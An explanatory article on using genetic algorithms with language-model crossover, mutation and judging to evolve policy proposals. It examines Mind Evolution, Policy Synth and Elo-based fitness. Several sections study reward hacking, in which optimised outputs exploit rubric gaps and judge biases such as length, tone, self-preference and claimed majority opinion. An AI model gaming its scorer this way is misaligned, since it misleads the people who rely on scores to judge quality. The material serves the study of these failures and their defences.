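# Evolving policy proposals with genetic algorithms scored by an AI model

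## How evolutionary search over written proposals works

A genetic algorithm is a search method modeled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, makes new candidates by combining and altering the better ones, and repeats the process. John Holland described the method in a 1975 book. For decades the candidates were mostly strings of numbers or symbols, because a simple program can cut those up and recombine them. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues a text. The text can include an instruction, or prompt, so an LLM can merge two paragraphs or rewrite one. Genetic algorithms can therefore now work on ordinary prose, including proposals for what a city or government should do.

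Few systems apply evolutionary search to public policy. Bjarnason, Gambrell and Lanthier-Welch (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence*, describe Policy Synth, a toolkit that combines, alters and ranks written solutions to public problems. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, search for combinations of measures against harms from AI. Other researchers have used the same methods on travel plans and scientific hypotheses, where they could check the results against firmer evidence than opinion.

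### The loop

The search starts from an initial population. Barnett and colleagues draw theirs at random, using about 200 combinations of measures for one of the harms they study. In *HypoEvolve* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system that proposes new uses of existing drugs against cancer, a language model reads the literature and writes six hypotheses. Each generation then repeats the same steps.

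The program first gives each candidate a fitness score and uses only that score to decide what happens to it. The classic rule for selecting parents is the roulette wheel, which gives each candidate a chance in proportion to its score: if candidate i has score f_i, its chance on each spin is f_i / (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n). The rule is designed to leave weak candidates a small chance, since one may contain a good part that no stronger candidate has. The wheel needs positive scores, and the chances depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Liu and colleagues instead use a tournament, in which the program draws two candidates at random and the higher scorer becomes a parent. With six candidates and no ties, the best wins a third of the tournaments, the fifth wins one in fifteen and the last wins none.

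Crossover then makes a new candidate by combining two parents, and mutation makes one by altering a single parent. Either can produce a candidate worse than what it started from, so the program usually keeps the best existing ones. Barnett and colleagues copy the three best candidates unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism. *HypoEvolve* pools parents and offspring and keeps the best six, so a new hypothesis gets in only if it outranks an old one.

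The loop stops after a fixed number of generations (three in *HypoEvolve*) or after several generations without a new best candidate. It can also stop when a candidate fully solves the problem, if that can be checked, which is rarely possible for policy problems.

### A list of measures, or free text

A program can store a proposal in two ways, and the choice changes what crossover and mutation are.

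The older way to represent a proposal is as a list of possible measures, each switched on (1) or off (0). Barnett and colleagues have 31 possible measures against political manipulation, so each candidate is a row of 31 ones and zeros, and there are 2^31 possible rows, just over two billion. To see how candidates are combined, take two parents with only eight traffic measures each, 11001001 and 01110010. Two-point crossover picks two cutting points at random, say after the second and fifth entries, and swaps the entries between them. Here, 001 in the first parent is swapped with 110 in the second, which makes the offspring 11110001 and 01001010. Mutation flips single entries. In Barnett's program, parents cross with probability 0.80 and are otherwise copied unchanged, and each entry then flips with probability 0.03. Experts judged only 22 of the 31 measures feasible, and in a row of 22 entries,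 mutation leaves about half of all offspring unchanged.

These operators use no information about traffic or politics. They take almost no compute and always return a valid row, but they can't produce a measure that isn't on the list. They can turn a $5 charge into a $3 one only if each has its own entry.

Free text has no entries to swap, and joining halves of two paragraphs would mostly produce nonsense, so a language model is instructed to carry out crossover and mutation. *HypoEvolve* has two prompts for crossover. With "combination", the model integrates compatible arguments or evidence from both parents, and with "inspiration", it uses the parents as a starting point for a different explanation. For mutation, the model either replaces the proposed drug and keeps the argument, or re-examines the assumptions and looks for another explanation. *EvoX* (2026) sorts such instructions by the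 size of the change, from local refinement through structural redesign to free-form edits of any scope. Ordinary code normally handles the bookkeeping. *PathWise* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the model writes the offspring while scoring and population updates happen outside it.

Combining proposals as free text can yield measures that were in neither parent. It can also lose the clause that made a parent good, because nothing forces the model to carry it over. Readers can't see at a glance which parent each part came from, as they could with a row of ones and zeros.

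### Language model crossover

The free-text operators derive from a simpler idea. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2024) noticed that a model that continues text will also continue a list. Their program picks a few parents at random, lists them in a prompt, and takes the next lines the model writes as offspring. The operation is a mutation when the prompt contains one parent and a crossover when it contains several. A separate mutation step is unnecessary because the model may add material that none of the parents had.

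The first tests of language model crossover used strings of ones and zeros, where its behaviour is easy to measure. Three parents were enough to produce new and valid strings, and larger models did better. Offspring also resembled their parents, which selection depends on. But the method was no better than the classic operators at searching for such strings. When the goal was a string of ten ones, ordinary one-point crossover with random flips succeeded in all 20 runs, and language model crossover succeeded in 16 of 20.

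Language model crossover showed its advantage with real text. In a test that evolved prompts for an image generator and scored the pictures on redness, greenness or blueness, it clearly beat a version that cut and joined prompts at random points, but only when the list of prompts had a heading that stated the goal. Without the heading, the two performed about equally well. A good part of the gain therefore seems to come from telling the model what the search is for, and later systems have gone further by giving the model whole paragraphs of instructions.

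To mutate a proposal, the model reads the parent and the task and tries to write something better, rather than making random changes. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same loop on eight tasks, including route planning and prompt writing, and collected about 72,000 candidates. Searches tended to end better when the model improved more often on the best score so far, usually by a little. This frequency explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's ability to solve the task in one attempt, while the novelty of the model's offspring did not predict the result. A program could compute the score for all eight tasks, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are well behind today's. Frequent small gains may not be as good a sign when another model assigns the scores, since a small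 gain may then reflect only a small change of phrasing.

### Mind Evolution

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that such a loop can improve written plans. It describes Mind Evolution, a system built at Google DeepMind and tested mainly on TravelPlanner. Each TravelPlanner problem states a traveller's budget, dates and preferences in plain language, and the system must write an itinerary that satisfies them all.

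A model first writes several plans independently. A checking program then reads each plan, deducts points for every broken constraint, and lists the faults in words. To make offspring, the system shows a model up to five parents together with their faults. The model first acts as a critic, analysing what went wrong and how the plans might be combined, and then as an author, writing a new plan. This single step performs both crossover and mutation. The system selects parents using a variant of roulette-wheel selection, in which a plan's chance of being chosen grows with the exponential of its score. The exponential is always positive, so the method works even when scores are zero or negative.

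A population under selection tends to fill up with near-copies of its best member. To slow this, Mind Evolution divides its population into four islands that evolve separately, except that each regularly sends copies of its five best plans to the next. Every three generations, the search replaces the populations of the two islands with the lowest average scores with strong plans from elsewhere, which a model picks to be different from one another. On the hardest trip-planning problems, which have ten cities, the search solved 87.5% with islands and 77.4% with one large population, given 800 candidates in both cases.

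With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model, Mind Evolution solved 95.6% of the TravelPlanner validation problems. A single attempt solved 5.6%, and best-of-n, which generated up to 800 independent plans until one passed, solved 55.6%. The comparison with best-of-n somewhat overstates evolution's advantage, because the problems don't state some of the constraints, such as never visiting the same restaurant twice. A system learns of these only from the checker's list of faults, which best-of-n never uses. A fairer comparison is with the baseline that repeatedly revised ten plans using the same feedback, which solved 82.8%. Within Mind Evolution, adding the feedback raised success from 76.1% to 91.1%.

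A program checked every plan against rules that can be tested exactly, such as staying within budget and not repeating a restaurant. Lee and colleagues name this reliance on a program as the main limitation of their work and leave judging by language models for later. The finding that carries over to policy is that a model can usefully recombine and repair prose when the score is trustworthy. Policy proposals cannot be scored the same way, because no program can read a proposal for a congestion charge and calculate how many minutes it will save.

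### Where the fitness score comes from

When a program can compute a candidate's score, the result is the same every time and nobody has to argue about it. Most of what people want from a policy can't be computed this way, so a language model acts as the judge, scoring candidates or choosing between them.

A judge can give an absolute score. Barnett and colleagues have a model write short stories about an AI harm, then rewrite them as if certain measures were in force. A judge rates the severity and reach of the harm from 1 to 5 in both versions, and the drop counts as the benefit of the measures. The search therefore maximises the perceived mitigation of a harm in a story, as Barnett and colleagues stress. Absolute scores are easy to add up and compare across generations, but they are so coarse that two proposals of quite different merit can both get a 4.

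With a rubric, the judge answers a written list of yes-or-no questions, and the score is the number of yeses. This makes it easy to see why a candidate scored as it did, but anything the list leaves out does not affect the score.

The judge can also compare candidates in pairs. In *HypoEvolve*, a model decides which of two hypotheses is stronger, or declares a tie, for every pair in the pool. With six parents and six offspring, that makes 66 comparisons per generation. A statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model, then finds a strength s for each candidate such that the chance of i beating j is s_i / (s_i + s_j). Elo ratings, which are used in chess, work similarly. Choosing the better of two texts is often easier than scoring one, but the result is relative. If ratings rise from generation to generation, the same judge prefers the newer candidates to earlier ones, but the whole population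 may still be poor.

People can also score candidates, but they can hardly rate thousands of them, so Barnett collected ratings of the individual measures beforehand. Members of the public rated how far they agreed with each measure (1 to 7) and how urgent they found it (1 to 3). The product of the two averages counted toward the fitness of every combination that contained the measure. This works for a list of measures but not for free text, because the search keeps producing sentences that nobody has rated.

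All of these stand in for the intended quality of a proposal, which is what the users of the search want from it. For a traffic proposal, that might be shorter journeys on terms residents will accept. Over-optimisation is further search that raises the fitness score while intended quality stalls or falls. It can happen without any trick, because selection favours candidates that the judge has overrated. Gaming the score, or reward hacking, is the narrower case in which a candidate gains fitness through an error or gap in the scoring, whether or not this was intended.

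Meyerson and colleagues used evolutionary search to try to make gloomy quotations more cheerful while keeping as much of their original spirit as possible. A small model that classifies the mood of a sentence scored the results. When the search moved far enough from the original, it often produced repetitive, unrelated text, such as "You are the best that ever happened to me!" three times in a row. This text could still score well because it was positive and the classifier measured only mood.

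### One generation by hand

Suppose a city wants less congestion at rush hour, and a judge scores proposals against five questions: whether the proposal names the body that will carry it out, says where the money comes from, gives a start date, says how the city will measure the result, and addresses the effect on low-income residents. The initial population has four invented proposals.

| | Proposal | Body | Money | Date | Measure | Low-income | Score | Chance per spin |
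|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | From January the transport department will charge drivers $5 to enter the centre at rush hour, pay for the cameras out of the charge, and publish a monthly count of cars. | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 | 40% |
| B | The bus company will use parking fees to run a bus every five minutes on the ten busiest routes, with half fares for low-income residents. | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 3 | 30% |
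| C | In June the roads department will retime the traffic lights on the ring road. | yes | no | yes | no | no | 2 | 20% |
| D | More people should cycle to work, and a count each spring should show whether they do. | no | no | no | yes | no | 1 | 10% |

The scores add up to 10, so A takes four tenths of the roulette wheel, B three tenths, and so on. (If the rubric had given every proposal ten extra points for correct spelling, their chances of selection would have been nearly equal, at 28, 26, 24 and 22%.) The program draws random numbers between 0 and 1. The first, 0.26, falls in A's slice, and the second, 0.55, falls in B's.

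For the crossover, a model is told to merge A and B into one coherent proposal. It writes E: "From January the transport department will charge drivers $5 to enter the centre at rush hour and spend the money on a bus every five minutes on the ten busiest routes, with half fares for low-income residents." E is arguably better than either parent, because drivers who give up the car have another way into town. It scores 4, no more than A. The merger added the answer on low-income residents but dropped the monthly count.

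A third spin gives 0.83, which selects C for mutation. The model receives C, along with the questions C failed, and has to revise it. Mind Evolution similarly gives a model the faults of a travel plan. The result is F: "In June the roads department will retime the traffic lights on the ring road, with full regard for low-income residents." The judge again finds a body and a date, and now also a mention of low-income residents, so F scores 3.

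Six candidates now compete for four places. E and A survive with 4 points each, B and F survive with 3 each, and C and D are dropped. The population's average score has risen from 2.5 to 3.5. The only proposal about cycling was eliminated, more because it was vague than because cycling was a bad idea.

F replaced its parent, C, although the two describe the same policy. The lights change at the same moments under both, and low-income residents don't get to work any sooner or more cheaply under F. Yet F now scores the same as B, which offers half fares. In the next generation, F has a 21% chance of being selected on each spin, where C would have had 15%, and any proposal that crosses with F can pick up the phrase.

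## How selection magnifies a judge's errors

An error like the one that gave proposal F its extra point does little harm when a person reads one proposal. But a search keeps the highest scorers among hundreds, so the proposals it keeps are more likely than the rest to have been scored too high.

The harm depends on the kind of error. A random error, or noise, changes when the judge scores the same text again. A systematic error, or bias, repeats each time because it depends on something in the text or in how the program prompts the judge.

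### Random errors

Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus noise, where the two are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A program scores 200 candidates once each and keeps the best. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 200 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average about 2.75 × 1.41 = 3.9 above the mean.

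Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a lead is real:

expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so the winner is about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average candidate and the other half of its lead is luck. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the top scorer.

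Drawing more candidates still improves quality, but slowly. The best of 10 leads by 2.2 in score and 1.1 in quality, and the best of 10,000 leads by 5.4 in score and 2.7 in quality. The overestimate grows with more candidates, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this form can't make quality decline, however strong the selection. Noise with rare, very large errors might make it decline.

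Elitism can keep a candidate in the population because of one lucky score. Suppose noise raises an average candidate's first score by two standard deviations, and the program stores that score and copies the candidate into every new generation. A newcomer that is one standard deviation better will beat the stored score only if noise raises its own score by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. If the judge scored both afresh, the newcomer would win 76% of the time. Under roulette-wheel selection, the lucky candidate also becomes a parent more often than it should.

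With noise this large, a program gains more by scoring each candidate several times than by adding candidates. Averaging four independent scorings cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter and raises the share of the winner's lead that is real from 50% to 80%. The best of 200 candidates is then about 2.5 standard deviations above average in quality. Scoring 800 candidates once each would take the same 800 scorings but give only 2.2.

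### Systematic errors

Averaging repeated scores does not remove bias. If a judge adds a point to every proposal that mentions low-income residents, the average of a hundred scores for such a proposal will still be one point too high. Most errors of current judges seem to be of this kind. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent the same pairs of answers twice to five 2026 language models. On a set of varied user questions, the models repeated 91 to 98% of their verdicts but agreed with the dataset about which answer was better in only 72 to 80% of cases. Some of the dataset's labels are debatable, but random variation in the models' verdicts explains little of the disagreement.

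*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example in which the effect of selecting on a biased score can be calculated exactly. A model can write only five outputs, a to e, and it writes some far more often than others. Two judges, A and B, score the outputs, each with its own errors.

| Output | How often the model writes it | Quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
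| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A scores a, b and c nearly correctly but badly overrates d and e. Because a, b and c make up 96% of what the model writes, the judge's scores on a random sample of outputs would be off by only 0.05 on average, so an ordinary test probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

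To work out what best-of-n returns, list the outputs from the lowest score to the highest, and let F_i be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than output i. All n draws score no higher than i with probability F_i^n, so output i wins with probability F_i^n − F_{i−1}^n. For c and n = 10 this is 0.96^10 − 0.80^10, or about 56%. The same formula gives the rest of the table for judge A:

| n | a wins | b wins | c wins | d wins | e wins | Average quality | Average score |
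|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 56% | 29% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 59% | 39% | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

At first, extra draws replace a and b with c, and quality more than doubles, peaking at 0.68 with eight draws. After that, extra draws mostly replace c with d and e, which the model rarely writes but which always win when they appear. With 100 draws, quality is slightly lower than with a single draw and no judge, although the score has more than tripled. Because the score rises with every row, someone who watched only the score would miss the decline in quality.

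A judge's errors on the best candidates matter far more than its average error. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a study of training with rubrics, analyses when over-optimisation does damage and similarly concludes that this depends mainly on how accurate the scores are for high-quality outputs.

Judge B makes its mistake at the other end, giving its highest score to a, which is both the worst output and the most common. Any selection therefore lowers quality, from 0.31 with one draw to 0.18 with two and nearly zero with ten. But a large error can be harmless if it leaves the ranking intact. If a judge rates everything exactly 0.3 too high, best-of-n returns the same winners as it would with a perfect judge. Errors do damage when they change the order of the candidates, especially near the top.

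### How far selection can go

Best-of-n can't move arbitrarily far from what the model would have written anyway. An output can win only if the model draws it at least once, so n draws can make no output more than n times as common. Output e, at 0.5%, can't exceed 5% of the winners when n is 10. The usual measure of the overall movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times more common selection has made each output, and averages this over the winners. For best-of-n, it is at most

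log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. That is 1.4 for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 4.3 for 200, so the limit rises slowly even when the search grows a lot.

The limit on movement doesn't limit harm in the same way. Selecting from ten draws with judge A moves the outputs by 1.3 and doubles their quality, while selecting with judge B moves them by only 0.7 and ruins them. Wahi also shows that selection can widen the gap between average score and average quality by at most M × √(KL/2), where M is the width of the range of the judge's errors. For judge A, M is 1, so the bound for ten draws is 0.84, while the gap actually widens by 0.14. For 100 draws the bound exceeds 1, which restricts nothing because the errors span a range of only 1.

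Both calculations assume independent draws from a model whose instructions stay the same. In an evolutionary search, this holds only for the initial population. In later generations the model's prompt includes earlier winners, so an output that was rare at first can become common. Under best-of-n, the model must write output e unaided each time it wins, whereas an evolutionary search may need to find it only once, because elitism keeps it and crossover can use it as a parent. Evolution could therefore reach the harmful part of the curve with fewer candidates than the formula implies, though it could also reach good outputs sooner.

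### Measured curves

To detect over-optimisation in an experiment, researchers need a measure of the outputs' quality that is separate from the score the search uses. People can't rate tens of thousands of texts, so researchers usually use ratings from a larger or stronger model as that measure. The experiments below used best-of-n or reinforcement learning (which trains a model to produce high-scoring outputs more often), not evolution.

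Gao and colleagues set the pattern in 2022. They took a model with 6 billion parameters, trained to predict people's preferences, as the standard of quality. Smaller models learned from its verdicts and then served as judges, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, quality under best-of-n followed the curve

quality = d × (α − β × d)

where α measures how quickly selection pays off at first and β how strongly the judge's errors come to count against it. The curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the sizes and peaks are history, but later experiments have found the same shape.

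Khalaf and colleagues studied best-of-n with small judges trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 25% label noise in some runs. The judges scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. In a number of runs, quality rose and then collapsed while the score kept climbing. In a separate test, they made the score equal to quality except among the top few per cent of answers, where they reversed the order. When they reversed only the top 5%, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower scorer beat plain best-of-n by about 10% from roughly 50 draws onwards. Roulette-wheel selection also sometimes picks lower scorers, whereas elitism always keeps the highest.

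Their further claim that quality can change direction at most once as selection grows stronger is too simple. It allows only four curves: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline. A few lines of arithmetic with Wahi's formula confirm that quality can also rise, fall and rise again if a judge overrates a band of poor candidates just below the very best ones. A search that stops at the first decline might then miss something better, although nobody could tell this from the score.

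Training a judge on more human judgments makes it more reliable, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let them choose among up to 8,192 answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model as a proxy for quality. With M comparisons, the best quality that selection could reach grew in line with √(log M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that five-hundredfold increase in data. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the result carries over from chat answers to policy, a city that trained a judge on its residents' choices should expect the first few thousand choices to help far more than the next few thousand.

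### Rubrics as targets

The judges in those experiments were models trained to output a score. Searches over policy proposals tend to use general language models given a rubric or a prompt. Several 2026 experiments, all using reinforcement learning, tested this kind of judge.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o mini scored them against a rubric, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from another benchmark. Both scores rose for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more steeply, by about 22 points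 from its peak within 600 steps.

A constant difference in strictness between the two judges would keep their curves apart but couldn't make one fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's own errors might have changed as the answers changed, and Yang and colleagues can't rule this out. They found that answers late in training became uniform and template-like, which is consistent with the model having learned to score well on the rubric. A neatly bulleted summary, for example, can satisfy "well-organized" whatever it contains. Randomly leaving out about half of the criteria at each training step reduced the drop on science questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points, so using fixed criteria probably caused some of the drop, but far from all of it.

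*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of error that a single score would mix up. A judge may tick a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important, in which case even a perfect judge rewards the wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty scoring in training, reports that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly ticked criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but even with that judge, other judges comparing answers without a rubric preferred those of the model before training on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge can stop F's phrase about low-income residents from earning a point, but it can't fix the worked example's rubric, which has no criterion for reducing congestion.

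Comparing two searches by the final scores they optimised can also lead to choosing the worse one. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tested a training method that gives less weight to poorly supported scores. The method ended with a lower optimised score than standard training (0.549 against 0.564), but an independent judge rated its answers higher (0.317 against 0.271).

### Which biases a search can exploit

Researchers have measured many biases in language-model judges, but a search can exploit only those that raise the score for a feature a candidate can acquire. Biases that lower the score for a feature also distort the search, by eliminating candidates that have it.

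The best-known problem with AI judges was once that the order of two texts affected the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts in 100 change when the texts swap places, beyond those that change when the judge repeats the same comparison. The figures were 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A candidate's text cannot affect its position, so a program that shuffles the order turns this bias into noise. But a program that always shows the surviving candidate first would give it a small permanent advantage over every newcomer.

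Length is easy to exploit because a mutation need only add sentences, but whether this raises a proposal's score depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured preference for the longer answer in somewhat older models, on a scale where zero means no preference. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers at −0.12. Among judges that assess images as well as text, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length had an even stronger effect than order. The 2026 judges in the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues all penalised padding, even when the better answer was the padded one. A search using such a judge would favour short proposals, which would remove padding but might also remove detail that the judge mistakes for padding.

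Tone and citations sway the newest judges as much as they swayed older ones. Adding an invented citation to the better answer often made these judges reject it. A search that uses them therefore can't gain by inventing references, but it might discard proposals that cite their evidence. That would be a serious fault in a policy search, though real citations may fare better, since some of the invented ones were implausible.

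Cheap judges are attractive for a search that needs thousands of verdicts, but they are easier to exploit. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. Five of the eight leaned towards an answer when the prompt claimed that most people preferred it, a claim a proposal could easily contain. None of the 2026 language models did so to a comparable degree. Judging by the decision models' probabilities, most of the tested cues mainly affected close calls. Across most tests, 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence flipped, compared with 3% of those given with more than 90%. Late in a search, when the surviving proposals are similar, nearly every comparison may be a close call.

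Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. *MM-JudgeBias* found it in the judges it tested, while in *Judging the Judges* it varied from model to model. It is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses that a simple comparison does not separate self-preference from a difference in quality. Lukassen and colleagues did not test for it. If one model writes and judges every candidate, all of them share the advantage, and it mostly cancels out. It matters when the initial population includes proposals by people, since these could lose to versions that the model has rewritten but not improved. *Who Judges Matters* also cites work that links self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. If that link holds, each rewriting by the same model could raise the score a little without improving the policy.

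Whether optimisation exploits a bias also depends on how easily the model discovers it by chance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed for planting known biases in a judge and then training a model against it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to find.

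## Policy Synth, which ranks written proposals by a model's votes

Policy Synth is an open-source toolkit that searches the web for answers to a public problem, writes them up as short proposals and then evolves the proposals. The Citizens Foundation, an Icelandic non-profit that makes software for public participation, has developed it since June 2023 with The Governance Lab (GovLab), an American research centre.

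Policy Synth automates parts of Smarter Crowdsourcing, a method GovLab first used in 2015 to advise the government of Quito on preparing for a volcanic eruption. Bjarnason and colleagues write that staff list the problems behind a larger challenge, invite experts to a two-hour video session on each problem, and turn the experts' ideas into detailed recommendations. The last step alone has taken three to six months. The developers wanted Policy Synth to speed up this work and search more widely than a few dozen experts could.

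### From a web search to a population

The user first writes a short paragraph stating the problem. A model turns it into search queries, ranks them and sends the best to Google or Bing. In the 2024 version, the cheaper GPT-3.5 scanned the pages and GPT-4 studied the most promising ones. Another step condenses text without losing detail. About 10% of the condensed texts contained errors, so three further prompts check them for correctness, completeness and invented content. The process produces a ranked list of narrower problems. For a statement about the declining effectiveness of liberal democracies, the list included corruption, polarisation and disinformation.

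The program then searches the web again, this time for solutions to each problem, and uses these published ideas to write hundreds of short proposals, which form the initial population. It removes duplicates and proposals it classes as not viable, though Bjarnason and colleagues don't explain how it does this. A model then lists pros and cons for each remaining proposal.

The program then evolves the proposals, prompting a model to carry out crossover and mutation and using another prompt to decide which proposals are better. The project's own description, which StandardLaw's *Policy Synth* copies, adds that new solutions from web searches keep entering the population, which helps keep it varied. Finally, the program develops chosen solutions into policy proposals, collects evidence on them in 22 categories, such as expert opinion and case studies, and evolves these proposals too.

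The paper shows example solutions after 5, 15 and 30 generations but doesn't give the population size. Fully automated tests ran for 5 to 20 days. Large runs cost between a few thousand and tens of thousands of dollars.

### The mutation prompt

The appendix contains the prompt for mutation but not the one for crossover. The developers ask for a high mutation rate and let the model add, change or remove features. Each new proposal must have only one core idea and a title that states its benefits, and it must not be a framework or a "holistic" approach. The model must also frame the proposal to convince politicians and governments to act. This framing may also sway the model that judges the proposals, whether or not the policy is good.

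In the example that follows the prompt, the parent proposal fights corruption by publishing government data so that citizens can monitor officials. The offspring is a programme to protect and reward whistleblowers. Both aim to expose corruption, but the offspring keeps nothing of the parent's measure. If most mutations were like this one, a high-scoring parent would be little better than a random starting point, and the search would resemble best-of-n because proposals would inherit little from their parents. One example can't show how often this happens, and crossover may preserve more.

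### What the judge reads

To vote, a judge reads the problem, two proposals, and the top pro and top con of each. It must decide which proposal is "more important and practical" and answer One, Two or Neither. The developers also tell it that philanthropic organisations will carry out the proposals in partnership with civil society organisations, community groups and legal advocacy groups.

In the example vote, the first proposal would revive democracy through civic education, modernised institutions and digital services. The second would introduce participatory budgeting, which lets residents decide how to spend part of a local budget. The judge chose the first, although it is the kind of broad programme that the mutation prompt forbids. The voting prompt doesn't mention that rule, and a judge can easily find a broad proposal more important simply because it covers more. The example shows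 that a rule for writing proposals doesn't affect selection unless the judge is also told to apply it, though a single vote doesn't establish that broad proposals usually win.

The model-written pros and cons add a source of error. If the model happened to write a mild con for one proposal and a damaging one for another, the first has an advantage unrelated to the merits of its policy. Repeating the vote won't average this out if the judge reads the same con each time. The order of the two proposals could also matter, since model judges from 2024 often changed their verdict when the texts swapped places. Bjarnason and colleagues don't report showing the judge each pair in both orders.

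### Elo ratings as fitness

The program turns the votes into Elo ratings, which serve as the fitness score. If proposals A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength s = 10^(R/400). The difference is that Elo changes the ratings after every vote, instead of fitting them to all the votes at once:

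new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and usually ½ for a tie. K sets how far a single vote can move a rating. Bjarnason and colleagues give neither the formula nor their value of K, so the following example uses 32, a common choice in chess.

One civic education proposal in the appendix has a rating of 1,228 (printed as 1.228, with a point for the thousands). Suppose the model compares it with a proposal rated 1,028. The gap is 200 points, so the higher-rated proposal's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points and rises to about 1,236, while its opponent falls to about 1,020. If it loses, both ratings move about three times as far, with the proposal falling 24.3 points to about 1,204 and its opponent rising to about 1,052.

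Bjarnason and colleagues preferred votes to absolute scores because they consider language models error-prone and try to give them the simplest possible tasks. They expected models, like people, to sort ten items intuitively but struggle with a hundred. A model that compares two texts at a time also doesn't have to apply one scale consistently across hundreds of separate readings, and it avoids most of the ties that coarse scores produce. The paper doesn't compare the two methods within Policy Synth, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

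Voting takes more calls to the model than absolute scoring. Comparing every pair of 65 proposals takes 2,080 votes, while absolute scoring needs only 65 scores. Elo can work with far fewer votes, because a win over a highly rated opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. But a rating based on few votes is a poor measure of a new proposal. If a new proposal starts at 1,000 and meets only opponents rated 1,000, it needs 22 straight wins to overtake the civic education proposal at 1,228. If the program carries ratings over from one generation to the next, older proposals have a head start.

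Elo ratings also can't show whether the population is improving. The winner of each vote gains as many points as the loser loses, so voting never changes the average rating. The average rises when the program drops low-rated proposals, but it would rise just as much if their replacements were no better. A judge would have to compare proposals from generation 15 directly with proposals from the initial population to find out whether the later ones are better.

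A proposal's rating can even change because of which other proposals are in the population. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because it compares one pair on cost and another on fairness. Each proposal wins one vote out of two, so they are tied. Then mutation produces a near-copy of B. A now wins two votes out of three and C only one, although neither has changed. Mutation often produces near-copies, whereas this problem doesn't arise in chess because players can't copy themselves. Lanctot (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, observes that Elo remains the most common way to compare AI agents despite several well-known deficiencies.

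### Where people can step in

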